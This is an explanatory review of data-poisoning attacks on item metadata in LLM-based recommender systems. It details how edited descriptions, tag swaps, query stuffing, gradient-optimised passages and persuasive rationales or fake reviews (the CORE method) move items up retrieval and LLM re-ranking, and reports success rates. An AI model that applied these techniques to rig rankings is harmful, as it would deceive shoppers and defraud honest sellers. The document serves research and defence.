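# Data Poisoning of Item Metadata in LLM-Based Recommender Systems

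## How does a recommender retrieve items with embeddings and re-rank them with a language model?

A recommender system chooses a short list of items for each user from a catalogue that may contain millions of films, products, flats or people to connect with. Many recommenders now do this partly by comparing the text attached to each item with a record of what the user liked before, then using a large language model (LLM) to rank the closest matches. This text is the item metadata, which includes the title, tags, genre, description and bullet points. Sellers, users or another language model often write it, rather than the company running the recommender.

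Metadata poisoning means changing an item's text so that the recommender ranks the item higher or lower than it would with honest text. A seller may want to promote a product that few people buy or demote a popular rival. The attacker needs only a way to edit text that the system will process, and doesn't need access to the recommender's code or fake customers.

The usual system works in two stages. A retriever picks a short list of candidates from the whole catalogue, then a re-ranker, here an LLM, reads the candidates' text and re-orders them. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) calls this two-stage design a prominent approach in large-scale search, with LLMs frequently doing the re-ranking. Papers on poisoning tend to call such a system a RAG recommender, after retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching documents and giving them to a language model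 along with the question.

Recommenders use two stages because a language model would take too long to rank a whole catalogue. In *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking*, Lyu and Xia (2026) timed OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol on candidate lists built from Amazon review data. The median time per user was 1.3 to 1.6 seconds for 20 candidates and 6.4 to 9.0 seconds for 200. Their book catalogue alone holds 495,063 titles, so a much faster method has to narrow it down first.

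### From item text to a candidate list

The operator first runs every item's text through an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that lie close together. For example, Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems*, joined each film's title, genres and ten most frequent tags into one string, cut it off at 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), and encoded it as 384 numbers. Encoding 49,157 films took about 25 seconds on an ordinary processor. The operator then stores the embeddings in an index, which is built to find the nearest ones quickly.

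The index stores embeddings computed from each item's text, so an edit to that text has no effect on retrieval until the encoder runs on the new version. *RAG-VisualRec* (Tourani, Nazary and Deldjoo, 2025), an open test pipeline for film recommendation, re-embeds every altered item with the original encoder settings, so the altered text affects both retrieval and re-ranking.

The user needs a vector in the same space. The common recipe averages the embeddings of items from the user's history:

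$$\mathbf{p}_u=\frac{\sum_i w_{u,i}\,\mathbf{z}_i}{\sum_i w_{u,i}}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the embedding of item $i$, and $w_{u,i}$ is the weight that the item gets for user $u$. Equal weights give the plain average, which *VLM4Rec* (2026) takes over a user's recent items and rescales to length 1. Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025), in *Poison-RAG*, a study of poisoned film tags, weight each film by the user's rating, or let the weight decay with time. Tourani and colleagues also tried the plain average but settled on a weight that rises with recency, because it gave better recommendations:

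$$w_{u,i}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-\alpha\,(t_i-\bar t_u)\right]}$$

where $t_i$ is the time of the rating, $\bar t_u$ is the average time of all the user's ratings, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply old items fade.

Other systems build the query vector from text. In *Training-Free LLM-Based Recommendation with Post-LLM Item Refinement Using Collaborative Signals* (2026), an LLM uses the user's history to generate a short profile of their tastes and likely next choices, and a text encoder turns that profile into the query vector.

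Whichever way the profile came about, the retriever scores every item by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their length:

$$s(u,i)=\frac{\mathbf{p}_u\cdot\mathbf{z}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{p}_u\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{z}_i\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means nothing in common. The $N$ highest scores form the candidate list.

For example, a user's history might contain two films, an election drama they gave five stars ten days ago and a film about a trial aboard a space station they gave three stars today. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers with no clear meaning, but this example uses only two. The first is how political a film is, and the second runs from period settings (negative) to outer space (positive). The election drama is at (1, 0) and the trial film at (0.6, 0.8). Weighting the films by stars gives a user profile of (0.85,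 0.30). Weighting them by recency, with $\alpha$ = 0.2 per day, gives the older film a weight of 0.27 and the newer one 0.73, so the profile is (0.71, 0.58). The catalogue has five other films.

| Film | What its text describes | Embedding | Cosine, star weights | Cosine, recency weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Near-future election thriller | (0.96, 0.28) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| B | Diplomats on a Mars colony | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.95 | 1.00 |
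| C | Mutiny on a starship | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| D | Lone astronaut adrift | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| E | Intrigue at a Tudor court | (0.80, −0.60) | 0.55 | 0.23 |

With $N$ = 3, the recommender sends A, B and C to the language model under both profiles. Film E falls short of the top three by 0.03 under star weights and by 0.59 under recency weights. How hard it would be to lift E into the top three with an edit therefore depends on how the operator builds profiles, which a seller usually cannot see.

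The averaging formula builds a user's profile from the text of films they have already watched, so poisoning the text of a widely watched film shifts the profile of everyone who has it in their history and changes their scores for every other film.

Some retrievers do not use item text. SASRec, which Lyu and Xia used to build their candidate lists, learns from the order in which people interact with items and represents each item only by an identifier. In such a system, an edited description has no effect until it reaches the re-ranker.

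### How the language model orders the candidates

The re-ranker receives a prompt with a written profile of the user, the text of the $N$ candidates, and an instruction to return the best $k$. Tourani and colleagues use $N$ = 50 and $k$ = 10. A short script can fill in the profile from the user's favourite genres and top-rated films, or an LLM can write it. If the model's answer does not parse as a list of item identifiers, their system falls back on the retriever's order. Giving the model a fixed pool of candidates also keeps it from recommending items that do not exist (*ProMax*, 2026).

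Recommenders differ in how much of an item's text they give the model. Lyu and Xia included the title, the categories and the first 250 characters of the description, so anything a seller wrote after that could not have affected their re-rankers' output. In the five-film example, the model receives the texts of A, B and C and returns, say, B and then A.

A recommender can prompt the language model to re-rank items in four main ways, which differ in how much one item's text can affect the others.

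Pointwise re-ranking scores each candidate on its own. Lyu and Xia asked the open model Qwen2.5 whether the user would interact with a given item next, and turned the raw scores for "no" and "yes", $z_0$ and $z_1$, into a probability:

$$s_{u,i}=\frac{\exp(z_1)}{\exp(z_0)+\exp(z_1)}$$

With $z_1$ = 2 and $z_0$ = 1, the item scores 0.73. Each item is scored separately, so fifty candidates need fifty scores, and altering one item's description can change only that item's score. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2025) objects that separate scores do not capture the comparisons between items that ranking requires, and that closed models such as GPT-4 do not expose the token scores the method needs. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) nevertheless reports a live test of a pointwise re-ranker in production in April and May 2026, on more than 200,000 recommendation traces. Click-through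 rose by 5.3% relative to the retriever's own order, scheduled visits rose by 4.8%, and each response took 4.2 seconds longer on average.

In pairwise re-ranking, the recommender gives the language model two candidates at a time and prompts it to choose the one that suits the user better. Comparing every pair among 50 candidates takes 1,225 comparisons. *Leveraging Reference Documents for Zero-Shot Ranking via Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length, and that researchers use sampling or sorting algorithms to reduce it.

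Listwise re-ranking puts many candidates into one prompt and asks the model to order them all. *RankLLM* (Sharifymoghaddam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software package for LLM re-ranking, describes how to handle long lists with overlapping windows. The model sorts the last items on the list, the window moves part of the way towards the top, and the model sorts again, until the window reaches the front. A window of 20 that moves ten places at a time carries its best ten items upwards at every step, so an item at place 100 can reach first place in a single pass. For 100 candidates, that pass takes nine model calls, according to the formula $\lceil (c-w)/b\rceil+1$ for $c$ candidates, window size $w$ and step $b$ in *Guiding Retrieval using LLM-based Listwise Rankers* (Rathee, MacAvaney and Anand, 2025). Because the candidates share a prompt, text in one of them can influence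 the places of all the others. Listwise re-ranking therefore gives the most opportunity for prompt injection, in which a model treats text placed in data as an instruction.

Setwise re-ranking lies between the pairwise and listwise methods. Each call gives the model a handful of candidates, the model picks only the best one, and a sorting algorithm builds the ranking from these picks. With sets of five, each call eliminates four items, so finding the top item among 50 takes 13 calls. Filling the lower places takes more calls.

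Lyu and Xia had GPT-6-Sol write out a complete order of the candidates. They could not run it the way they ran Qwen because OpenAI's interface exposes scores for only the 20 most likely tokens, and a pointwise pilot with one request per candidate was too slow. GPT-6-Sol did better than every other method in all twelve settings. They measured this with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right item is nearer the top. For books, with 20 candidates, GPT-6-Sol scored 0.444 and SASRec's own order scored 0.082. The advantage shrinks on long lists. With 200 films, GPT-6-Sol scored 0.099 and SASRec 0.096.

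The order of candidates in the prompt also affects the ranking. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2023), an early study of the method, found that LLM rankings were biased by item popularity and position in the prompt. Lyu and Xia measured the effect of order on OpenAI Decisions, an interface that runs on GPT-6-Luna and returns a probability for each option. They shuffled the same 20 candidates and compared the resulting rankings in pairs. In 35% of comparisons, the right film was in the top ten under one order and outside it under the other, although the average score hardly changed. If a poisoning test runs the re-ranker only once before an edit and once after it, a change caused by candidate order can therefore look like an effect of the edit, unless the test keeps the order fixed or averages over several orders.

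### Why the re-ranker cannot recover what retrieval dropped

The language model never sees film E. Its description could match the user's written profile perfectly, or could contain a command that the model would obey, and the result would be the same. Rathee and colleagues call this the bounded recall problem: an item that the first stage filters out has no chance in the second. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, state it as a chain of implications. Their retriever passes on ten products, a re-ranker orders those ten and keeps five, and a final LLM recommends three. Write $S_r$, $E_\rho$ and $S_g$ for an altered product's success at each of these steps, 1 if it gets through and 0 if it does not. Then

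$$S_g=1\;\Rightarrow\;E_\rho=1\;\Rightarrow\;S_r=1$$

Retrieving before re-ranking constrains the attacker because the retriever matches the same text that the attacker changes. An edit meant to raise an item's position in the re-ranking may lower its cosine score enough to drop it from the candidate list.

The retriever limits how many relevant items the re-ranker can recommend. Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii measured this limit with recall@N, the share of a user's relevant items that reach the candidate list. For users with almost no history, 200 candidates included 10.9% of the relevant films. Re-ranking did not help these users, as 1.1% of them had a relevant film in their top ten before it and 0.8% after. They attribute most of the shortfall to retrieval, but their results suggest the re-ranker also contributed, since a perfect one would have put a relevant film in the top ten for at least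 10.9% of users. Their re-ranker was a 22-million-parameter model trained on web search, far weaker than a current LLM. Their baseline figures also look wrong, since they report a recall of 61% for 200 films chosen at random from 49,157, when chance would give about 0.4%.

Better evidence on how the stages interact comes from LinkedIn, where a test in *PAIR* (2026) replaced the retrieval embedding behind a people-recommendation feature but left the ranker unchanged. Click-through rose by 7.5%, less than offline tests had suggested. *PAIR* attributes the difference to the ranker and the product rules that sit between retrieval and the screen. Although this change was benign, it shows that alterations at retrieval reach users in weakened form, through the same channel a poisoned embedding would use.

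Rathee and colleagues built a system that can recover some of the documents that retrieval misses. It stores in advance which documents resemble each other. When the re-ranker places a document near the top, the system adds that document's neighbours to the candidates, which raised recall by up to 28%. In a recommender with this feature, an edited item could also become a candidate by resembling an item that the re-ranker ranks highly.

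### Hit rate, nDCG and exposure

Researchers usually hide the last item each user interacted with and check where the system ranks it. Hit rate at $k$ (HR@$k$) is the share of users whose hidden item lands in the top $k$. If four users' hidden items rank 1st, 3rd, 8th and 12th, three are in the top ten, so HR@10 is 0.75.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, also rewards a high position. With a single held-out item at rank $r$ it reduces to

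$$\mathrm{nDCG@}k=\frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}\ \text{ if } r\le k,\ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The four users score 1, 0.5, 0.32 and 0, for an average of 0.45. If a user has several relevant items, the formula adds their discounted values and divides the sum by the total that the best possible order would give.

Exposure measures how often users see an item and how high it ranks in their lists, whether or not they want it. Nazary and colleagues define two versions in *Poison-RAG*. Binary exposure is 1 if the item appears in a user's list and 0 otherwise. Continuous exposure uses the same discount as nDCG, $1/\log_2(\mathrm{rank}+1)$. Suppose an attacker's film is at rank 2 for one of the four users, at rank 7 for another, and missing from the other two lists. Its binary exposure averages 0.5, and its continuous exposure averages (0.63 + 0.33)/4 = 0.24.

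If an edit lifts the film from rank 7 to rank 2 for the user whose held-out item was at rank 3, continuous exposure rises from 0.24 to 0.32, an increase of nearly a third. The held-out item slips to rank 4, which lowers average nDCG from 0.45 to 0.44, while hit rate stays at 0.75. An operator who watches only accuracy would have little reason to suspect anything.

### Who writes item text, and what an attacker may change

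On a marketplace, sellers write most of the titles and bullet points. Yin and colleagues fed these fields from Amazon's product-search data to their pipeline. On MovieLens, the film-rating site whose data many of these experiments use, users write the tags. Nazary and colleagues report in *Poison-RAG* that about 70% of items have no tags.

LLMs increasingly fill such gaps. *Poison-RAG* used GPT-3.5-turbo to write a description of each film from its title and genres, then used a keyword extractor to draw tags from the description. Tourani and colleagues had GPT-4o write plot summaries, and added automatic checks that compare each summary with the film's title, year, genres and tags. These checks catch off-topic summaries but miss those that faithfully repeat a tampered tag.

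A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and access. The goal is to promote or demote a target item. In *Poison-RAG*, the attacker wants to increase the exposure of long-tail items, which have few interactions, and reduce that of popular ones. The attacker may alter one, three or five tags per film but not the title or genre, since a changed title would reveal the attack. Although the changes to each film are small, the attack covers items from both ends of the catalogue, and no ordinary seller can edit rivals' listings on that scale. A person with many accounts might be able to do so on a site where anyone may add tags.

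Yin and colleagues sort attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. An attacker with no access inserts a fixed instruction without feedback on whether it works. A black-box attacker sees the system's outputs and has a second LLM revise the text until those outputs favor the target item. A white-box attacker reads the model's weights and computes which tokens would raise the target item's rank. Few sellers could do that against a commercial recommender, though many platforms use public encoders, whose weights anyone can download.

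Two limits keep the altered text close to the original. Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems*, write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\{\tilde D_i\}}\ \sum_i \Delta\,\mathrm{Exposure}(i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad H(D_i,\tilde D_i)\le\delta\,|D_i|\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{Sim}(D_i,\tilde D_i)\ge\sigma_{\min}$$

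where $D_i$ is the original description and $\tilde D_i$ the altered one. $H$ counts changed tokens, and $\delta$ is the edit budget. At their setting of 10%, a description of 80 tokens allows eight changes. $\mathrm{Sim}$ is the similarity of the two texts' embeddings under Sentence-BERT, a standard encoder, and has to stay above 0.80.

In practice, the limit on edits was looser than the formula implies. The paper's method was to tell an LLM to change 10% of the tokens and then measure the changes it made. One example rewrite in the paper grows from eleven words to twenty-five. Neither the edit limit nor the similarity limit requires the text to be true. A false claim that a film won a prize takes only a few tokens and would hardly change the similarity score.

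### Three meanings of poisoning

The literature uses one word for three different attacks, and an operator would have to repair each of them differently.

*Poison-RAG* uses "poisoning" to mean altering text in a live index. An attacker edits an item's description, and the system embeds it again. The retriever then matches against the new vector, and the LLM reads the new text. The attack doesn't change any model, so the operator can end it by restoring the old text and embedding it again.

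When an operator trains a retriever or re-ranker on altered catalogue text, that text affects the model's weights. Its influence can continue after the text is gone, until someone retrains the model on clean data.

In a fake-profile attack, also called shilling, the attacker invents users and ratings to mislead collaborative filtering, which recommends items based on who else liked them. The attack leaves the item text unchanged and would work on a recommender that doesn't use item descriptions.

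Papers do not always distinguish clearly between index attacks and training attacks. In *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks*, Nazary and colleagues define the attacker's gain as what happens after the system "retrains" on the altered descriptions, but later write that it "re-indexes or retrains". Their pipeline uses an off-the-shelf encoder and an OpenAI model accessed through its public API, and they mention training neither, so their results are best read as evidence about attacks on a live index.

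## How does a changed description move an item in embedding-based retrieval?

Editing an item's description changes its embedding, and therefore its score for every user. The item reaches a user's candidate list only if its score is higher than the N-th candidate's, which acts as a cut-off. If a user's cut-off is 0.65, raising the item's score from 0.60 to 0.64 doesn't get it onto the list, and lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 doesn't remove it. Cut-offs are higher when many other items lie close to the user's profile, as in a crowded genre.

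Suppose an item has the embedding (0, 1), and the seller adds text whose own embedding is (1, 0). If the encoder blends the old and new text 90:10, the result is (0.1, 0.9), or (0.11, 0.99) after rescaling to length 1.

| User profile | Score before | Score after | Cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 | Item enters the list |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.75 | Item drops out |

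The same edit gains one user and loses the other. For a small edit, the change in score is roughly

$$\Delta s\approx\varepsilon\,\big[\,\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf v-(\mathbf z\cdot\mathbf v)(\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf z)\,\big]$$

where $\mathbf p$ is the user's profile, $\mathbf z$ the item, $\mathbf v$ the added text (all of length 1) and $\varepsilon$ the share of new text. Here $\mathbf z\cdot\mathbf v$ is 0, so the item rises for users whose profiles point towards the added text and falls for users whose profiles point away from it.

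A smaller edit would have done better. At 93:7 the scores are 0.658 and 0.753, and the item appears in both lists. But the seller can't see the cut-offs, so they could find that ratio only by trial and error.

Real encoders compute a vector for each token, which depends on the words around it, and then reduce these vectors to one. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) explains that older encoders usually average the token vectors or take the vector of a special marker, while encoders built from LLMs usually take the last token's vector or an average. Only the averaging kind comes close to the 90:10 picture. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) gives some support to the idea that a small edit leaves the item near its old place, since it reports that fragments of a document often keep the whole document's meaning in embedding space. Contriever, a widely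 studied encoder, learns this directly because its training treats random crops of a document as equivalent to the whole.

### What each kind of edit does to the vector

An attacker can promote an obscure film by borrowing phrases from the descriptions of popular ones. Nazary and colleagues gave an LLM the descriptions of five popular neighbours and had it work their phrases into the target's text. Although the retriever doesn't measure popularity, popular films appear in many users' histories and so shape many profiles. Text that resembles a popular film's description should therefore lie near many profiles. But the borrowed phrases also move the film away from its own niche. In one example, the LLM added a sentence about technology and passion to the description of a film about courage in hard times, which would do little to match the film with users who wanted the original subject.

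In *Poison-RAG*, Nazary and colleagues limited this drift by scoring each candidate tag $t$ for item $i$ on both popularity and fit:

$$A'(t,i)=\log\frac{P(t\mid\text{popular})}{P(t\mid\text{long-tail})}\cdot\cos(\mathbf e_t,\mathbf e_i)$$

The full formula adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose a tag makes up 2% of the tags on popular films and 0.5% of those on long-tail films, and has a cosine of 0.6 with the target. It scores 1.39 × 0.6 = 0.83. A tag with an 8% share among popular films but a cosine of only 0.2 scores 0.55, so the attack selects the better-fitting tag, which is harder to notice and also moves the vector less.

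A cruder method is to copy the words of a likely query into the text. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) inserted search queries into randomly chosen passages and measured how often each altered passage ranked in the top five for its query. With the encoder BGE-base, passages with one copy of the query reached the top five 1.6% of the time, and those with three copies did so 42.9% of the time. Three copies of only the query's keywords reduced the rate to 19.4%. When the rest of the passage was random words, three copies of the full query raised it to 74.6%. Tamber and Lin suggest that this is because random words provide no coherent context to offset the query. In the blending picture, coherent text about another subject moves the vector towards that subject, while random words move it in no particular direction.

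When a recommender averages a user's past items instead of taking a query, the closest an attacker can come to copying the query is to use words common in the items that the intended users already like. If an LLM writes the user's profile as text, the attacker can use phrases that such profiles are likely to contain.

Emotive words such as "exhilarating" praise a film without describing its subject, so their effect depends on how much the encoder separates praise from topic. In the MovieLens tests by Nazary and colleagues, emotive rewrites meant to promote films raised the films' average retrieval rank with an OpenAI model but lowered it with a Sentence Transformer.

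An attacker who can read the encoder's weights can calculate which edits to make. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that starts from an ordinary passage and picks a token at random. It uses the gradient of the similarity score to estimate how much each possible replacement would raise the score. The attack tries the replacements with the highest estimates, then moves to another token, for 5,000 steps. The search does not reward grammatical text, so the passage turns into gibberish.

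Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, derived what a single text of this kind should aim for when it has to match a set of queries $Q$:

$$\max_{a}\ \Big(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E(q)\Big)\cdot E(a)$$

Here $E$ is the encoder and $a$ is the attacker's text. The best text has an embedding that points in the direction of the average of the target queries' embeddings. In a recommender, the target users' profiles would replace the queries. The text with the highest average score does not always put the item on the most users' lists. For the two users in the table, averaging gives the direction (0.14, 0.99), where the item scores 0.71 for both. No item can have a higher average, but the second user's cut-off is 0.75, so the item still drops off that user's list. An attacker who can insert many documents avoids this problem by grouping similar queries and writing one text for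 each group, but a seller editing one item has only one vector to place.

### Dilution, length and truncation

Adding irrelevant text to an item's description moves its vector away from the users who would have wanted it. Tamber and Lin measured this by taking the top-ranked passage for a query, adding a random sentence, and inserting the altered copy into the collection beside the original. With the sentence at the start, the copy reached the top five in 33% to 66% of cases across five encoders. With two sentences, the range fell to 16% to 39%. This is a strict test for a recommender, although the passages had all ranked first before the change. A recommender might keep 50 candidates, and the altered text would replace the original instead of being ranked against it.

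The damage was smaller when the sentence came at the end, where 54% to 84% of the copies stayed in the top five. Longer text also helped. Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o write relevant passages of about 50, 100 and 200 words and put one unrelated sentence at the start of each. With BGE-base, the share in the top five rose with length, from 49% to 56% and then 59%, but a fine-tuned version of the encoder E5 did worse at 200 words than at 100. An addition of fixed length can thus often hurt a long description less than a short one, but if the edit budget is a percentage of the text, longer descriptions allow longer additions.

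Yin and colleagues give the same explanation for why instructions aimed at the re-ranker can push a product out of retrieval. A fixed command doesn't describe the product, so it affects retrieval as any other unrelated sentence would.

Encoders also have a maximum input length, and operators may set a lower one. Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii used a 128-token limit, so text after that point could not move a film's vector. Text inserted near the beginning adds its own meaning and also pushes original text past the limit. If the re-ranker receives more of the description than the encoder does, an edit after the encoder's limit changes only the re-ranker's input.

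### Poisoned search collections, from 2023 to 2026

Most measurements of how far an attacker can push embeddings come from studies of corpus poisoning, in which researchers insert new documents into a collection used for web search or question answering. Zhong and colleagues established the approach in 2023 by inserting 50-token passages into collections of millions. They optimised the passages on one set of questions and tested them on unseen questions. They counted a success when at least one poisoned passage reached the top 20.

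Contriever was far more vulnerable to a single poisoned passage than the other four encoders in the main comparison. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with a collection of 2.6 million passages, one poisoned passage reached the top 20 for 84.2% of questions with Contriever and 0.0% to 1.0% with the others. With 50 poisoned passages, the rates for the other four ranged from 18.8% to 80.9%. Zhong and colleagues also tested passages longer than 20 tokens on one encoder and found that the extra length made no difference. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) later improved the token search and reported success rates about 15 and 17 points higher on ANCE, one of the encoders.

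Much of Contriever's weakness comes from scoring items by dot product, which, unlike cosine similarity, does not divide by the vectors' lengths. Doubling the length of an item's vector therefore doubles its score for every user with a positive cosine, even though the item matches their tastes no better. Li and colleagues link Contriever's vulnerability to this inflation of length, and Ben-Tov and Sharif also found dot-product encoders more vulnerable than cosine ones. Inflating a vector's length does not change its cosine similarity, so the most dramatic numbers from 2023 are a poor guide to how vulnerable a cosine-based recommender is.

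Li and colleagues repeated the gradient attack on eight retrievers, most of them built from LLMs. The table gives the share of unseen questions for which at least one of 50 poisoned passages reached the top 20. The attacker could read each retriever's weights.

| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
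| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer encoders are clearly harder to poison this way, but Li and colleagues could not explain why GTE resisted completely, because its developers have not published its training details. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% for the smallest encoder to 11.0% for the largest. Encoders whose embeddings all point in a narrow range of directions tended to be easier to poison, with a correlation of 0.91 on MS MARCO, but across only seven models. Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 encoder to spread its embeddings out, but it became no more stable under reworded queries, and they did not report a poisoning test on it.

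The low figures in the table also depend on the attack, which is an optimised version of the 2023 method. Ben-Tov and Sharif's stronger search put one passage in the top ten for more than 65% of unseen queries about its target concept. Trying to appear for all kinds of queries was much harder. By analogy, a seller should find it easier to reach fans of one genre than to reach everybody. *TROPT* (2026) applies its text-optimisation framework to E5-base-v2 and to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, whose weights are not public. Ten passages, each with an optimised string attached, succeeded on 72% to 76% of held-out queries.

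Text optimized using one encoder's gradients rarely works on another encoder. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% between similar models and zero between model families, and Li and colleagues found rates below 1% for every pair of the eight models they tested. A seller who guesses wrong about a platform's encoder would therefore gain almost nothing from such text.

Fluent text transfers to other retrievers far better than gradient-made text. In *VerTox*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to write false but readable documents that outrank the top genuine result. During training they scored the drafts with a single open encoder, SimLM, and penalised copying the query. They then inserted one document per query into collections searched by other retrievers. Averaged over eight datasets, documents from their best generator took first place for 82%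 of queries on BGE-base, 84% on RepLLaMA and 89% on Cohere's commercial encoder. Gradient-made text took first place for 1% or less. An 8-billion-parameter model that was prompted but not trained for the task reached 54% to 66% on the same three retrievers, which suggests that much of the success comes from writing clearly about the subject of the query.

A third technique alters a document's embedding and then decodes it back into text, but claims about it are less settled. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes its version as fast and transferable. However, when Huang and colleagues ran an attack of this type as a baseline, its average rate of reaching first place was 4% or less on every retriever it had not trained on. First place is hard to reach, so the attack might score better if any position in a longer list of results counted.

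The attacker in these experiments has freedoms that a seller lacks. Huang and colleagues' generator receives each query and its current top document, and writes a separate text for each query. A seller has one description for all users, cannot see their profiles, and must keep most of the honest text. Zhong and colleagues ran one test closer to the seller's situation, in which the passage had to begin with a fixed false message and the attack could change only the rest. This constraint lowered success on Contriever from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage, and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten.

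### Keyword and interaction-based retrieval

A keyword retriever compares words instead of embeddings. The standard formula, BM25, scores a text $d$ for a query $q$ as

$$\sum_{t\in q}\mathrm{idf}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|d|/\bar L\right)}$$

where $f(t,d)$ counts how often the word $t$ occurs in the text, $\mathrm{idf}(t)$ is larger for rarer words, $|d|$ is the text's length and $\bar L$ the average length. With the common settings $k_1$ = 1.2 and $b$ = 0.75, one occurrence in a text of average length earns 1.00 times the word's idf. Three occurrences earn 1.57, and no amount of repetition can earn more than 2.2. If the seller doubles the text's length with unrelated material, the single occurrence earns only 0.71.

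Dilution therefore also lowers scores in keyword retrieval, but only because the description gets longer. Adding "heist" to a description raises the item for queries that contain "heist" but not for queries about robberies that lack the word, whereas a dense encoder would shift the item for both. The added word lowers the item's scores for other queries only slightly, regardless of how close their subjects are to heists.

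The 2023 attack failed completely against BM25. Zhong and colleagues optimised passages against it for groups of questions and got texts such as the word "what" repeated 50 times, none of which reached the top 20 for any question. The passages they had made for Contriever also scored 0%. This shows how hard it is for one text to match many different queries by keywords, but BM25 may still be vulnerable to a seller who knows which words matter. Yin and colleagues compared BM25 with a dense encoder on 55 product queries common to both test sets, and for most attacks the choice made little difference. The one consistent exception was text that repeated the shopper's query, which ended about 2.2 places higher after re-ranking when the dense encoder had retrieved it. SPLADE, which learns weights for words and can add related ones, was as vulnerable to fluent text as the dense encoders, and ranked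 Huang and colleagues' documents first for 85% of queries.

In a retriever that learns only from interactions, such as SASRec, an edited description does not move the item. The edit could still have a delayed effect if the new description persuades more people to click, since those clicks become training data. In *Poison-RAG*, Nazary and colleagues describe retrieval from interaction history as an alternative design, but they attack only retrieval from text.

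The protection makes new and obscure items harder to retrieve. Such a retriever can learn nothing about an item with no interactions, and Nazary and colleagues count the ability to handle these items among the main advantages of text embeddings. Using text only for items without enough interactions would protect popular items from edited descriptions, but it would leave the long tail exposed, where sellers have most to gain from promotion.

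## How does item text sway the language model that re-ranks?

Once an item is on the candidate list, its text goes into the language model's prompt, usually alongside the text of its rivals. A seller can use that text to make claims that favour the item or to plant an instruction that the model follows. A seller who can read the model's weights can also search for a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to name the item first. Most experiments on these methods are frozen-context tests, which skip retrieval and put the altered item directly in the prompt, so they measure only the effect the text has once the item has reached the model.

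### Claims, comparisons and testimonials

A re-ranker has to rely on item descriptions because it has little other information about the items. If only one of two cameras is described as weather-sealed, the re-ranker should place that one higher for a hiker. But it usually can't check the description, so a false claim may affect the ranking as much as a true one.

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists five persuasive devices drawn from research on marketing, propaganda and deception: appeals to authority, claims that many people buy the product, false urgency, comparisons that disparage rivals, and a guided story that ends in a verdict. In one test, a car-engine hose moved from tenth place to first after the researchers added a story about a buyer's search to its listing. The story criticised two rival products by name. When several items share a prompt, text like this might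 lower the rivals' rankings as well as raise the target's.

*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces CORE, a method that automates the writing of such text. CORE only needs to submit lists to the re-ranker and read its output. An LLM receives the query, the candidates and the attacker's desired ranking, and drafts a rationale for that ranking. CORE adds the draft to the target item's text, runs the re-ranker, and scores how similar the resulting ranking is to the desired one. If the score is below 0.7, an LLM revises the draft and CORE tests it again. The text is written in two versions, one styled as a shopper's reasoning and the other as a past buyer's review.

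Jin and colleagues tested CORE on 15 Amazon categories with 200 products each. The candidates were ten search results, and the target was always the last one. The re-rankers were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3. With the better kind of text, the target reached first place in 80.3% of cases on average, the top three in 86.6% and the top five in 91.4%. They write that GPT-4o responds more to reasoning than to reviews, but reviews did slightly better in their own results for beauty, automotive and clothing products.

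CORE reports a baseline of 0%, so without an edit the last item never reached even the top five. Yu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CORE, reran the attacks on GPT-4o-mini and got a different baseline.

| Text added to the last item | Reached top three | Reached first place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | not given |
| Reasoning | 47.0% | 32.8% |
| Review | 66.7% | 55.6% |

A gain of 50 percentage points from a review is large, but well short of the 87 points that CORE's figures imply. The cause of the gap is unclear because the rerun used a different re-ranker and a sixth of its queries concerned web passages instead of products.

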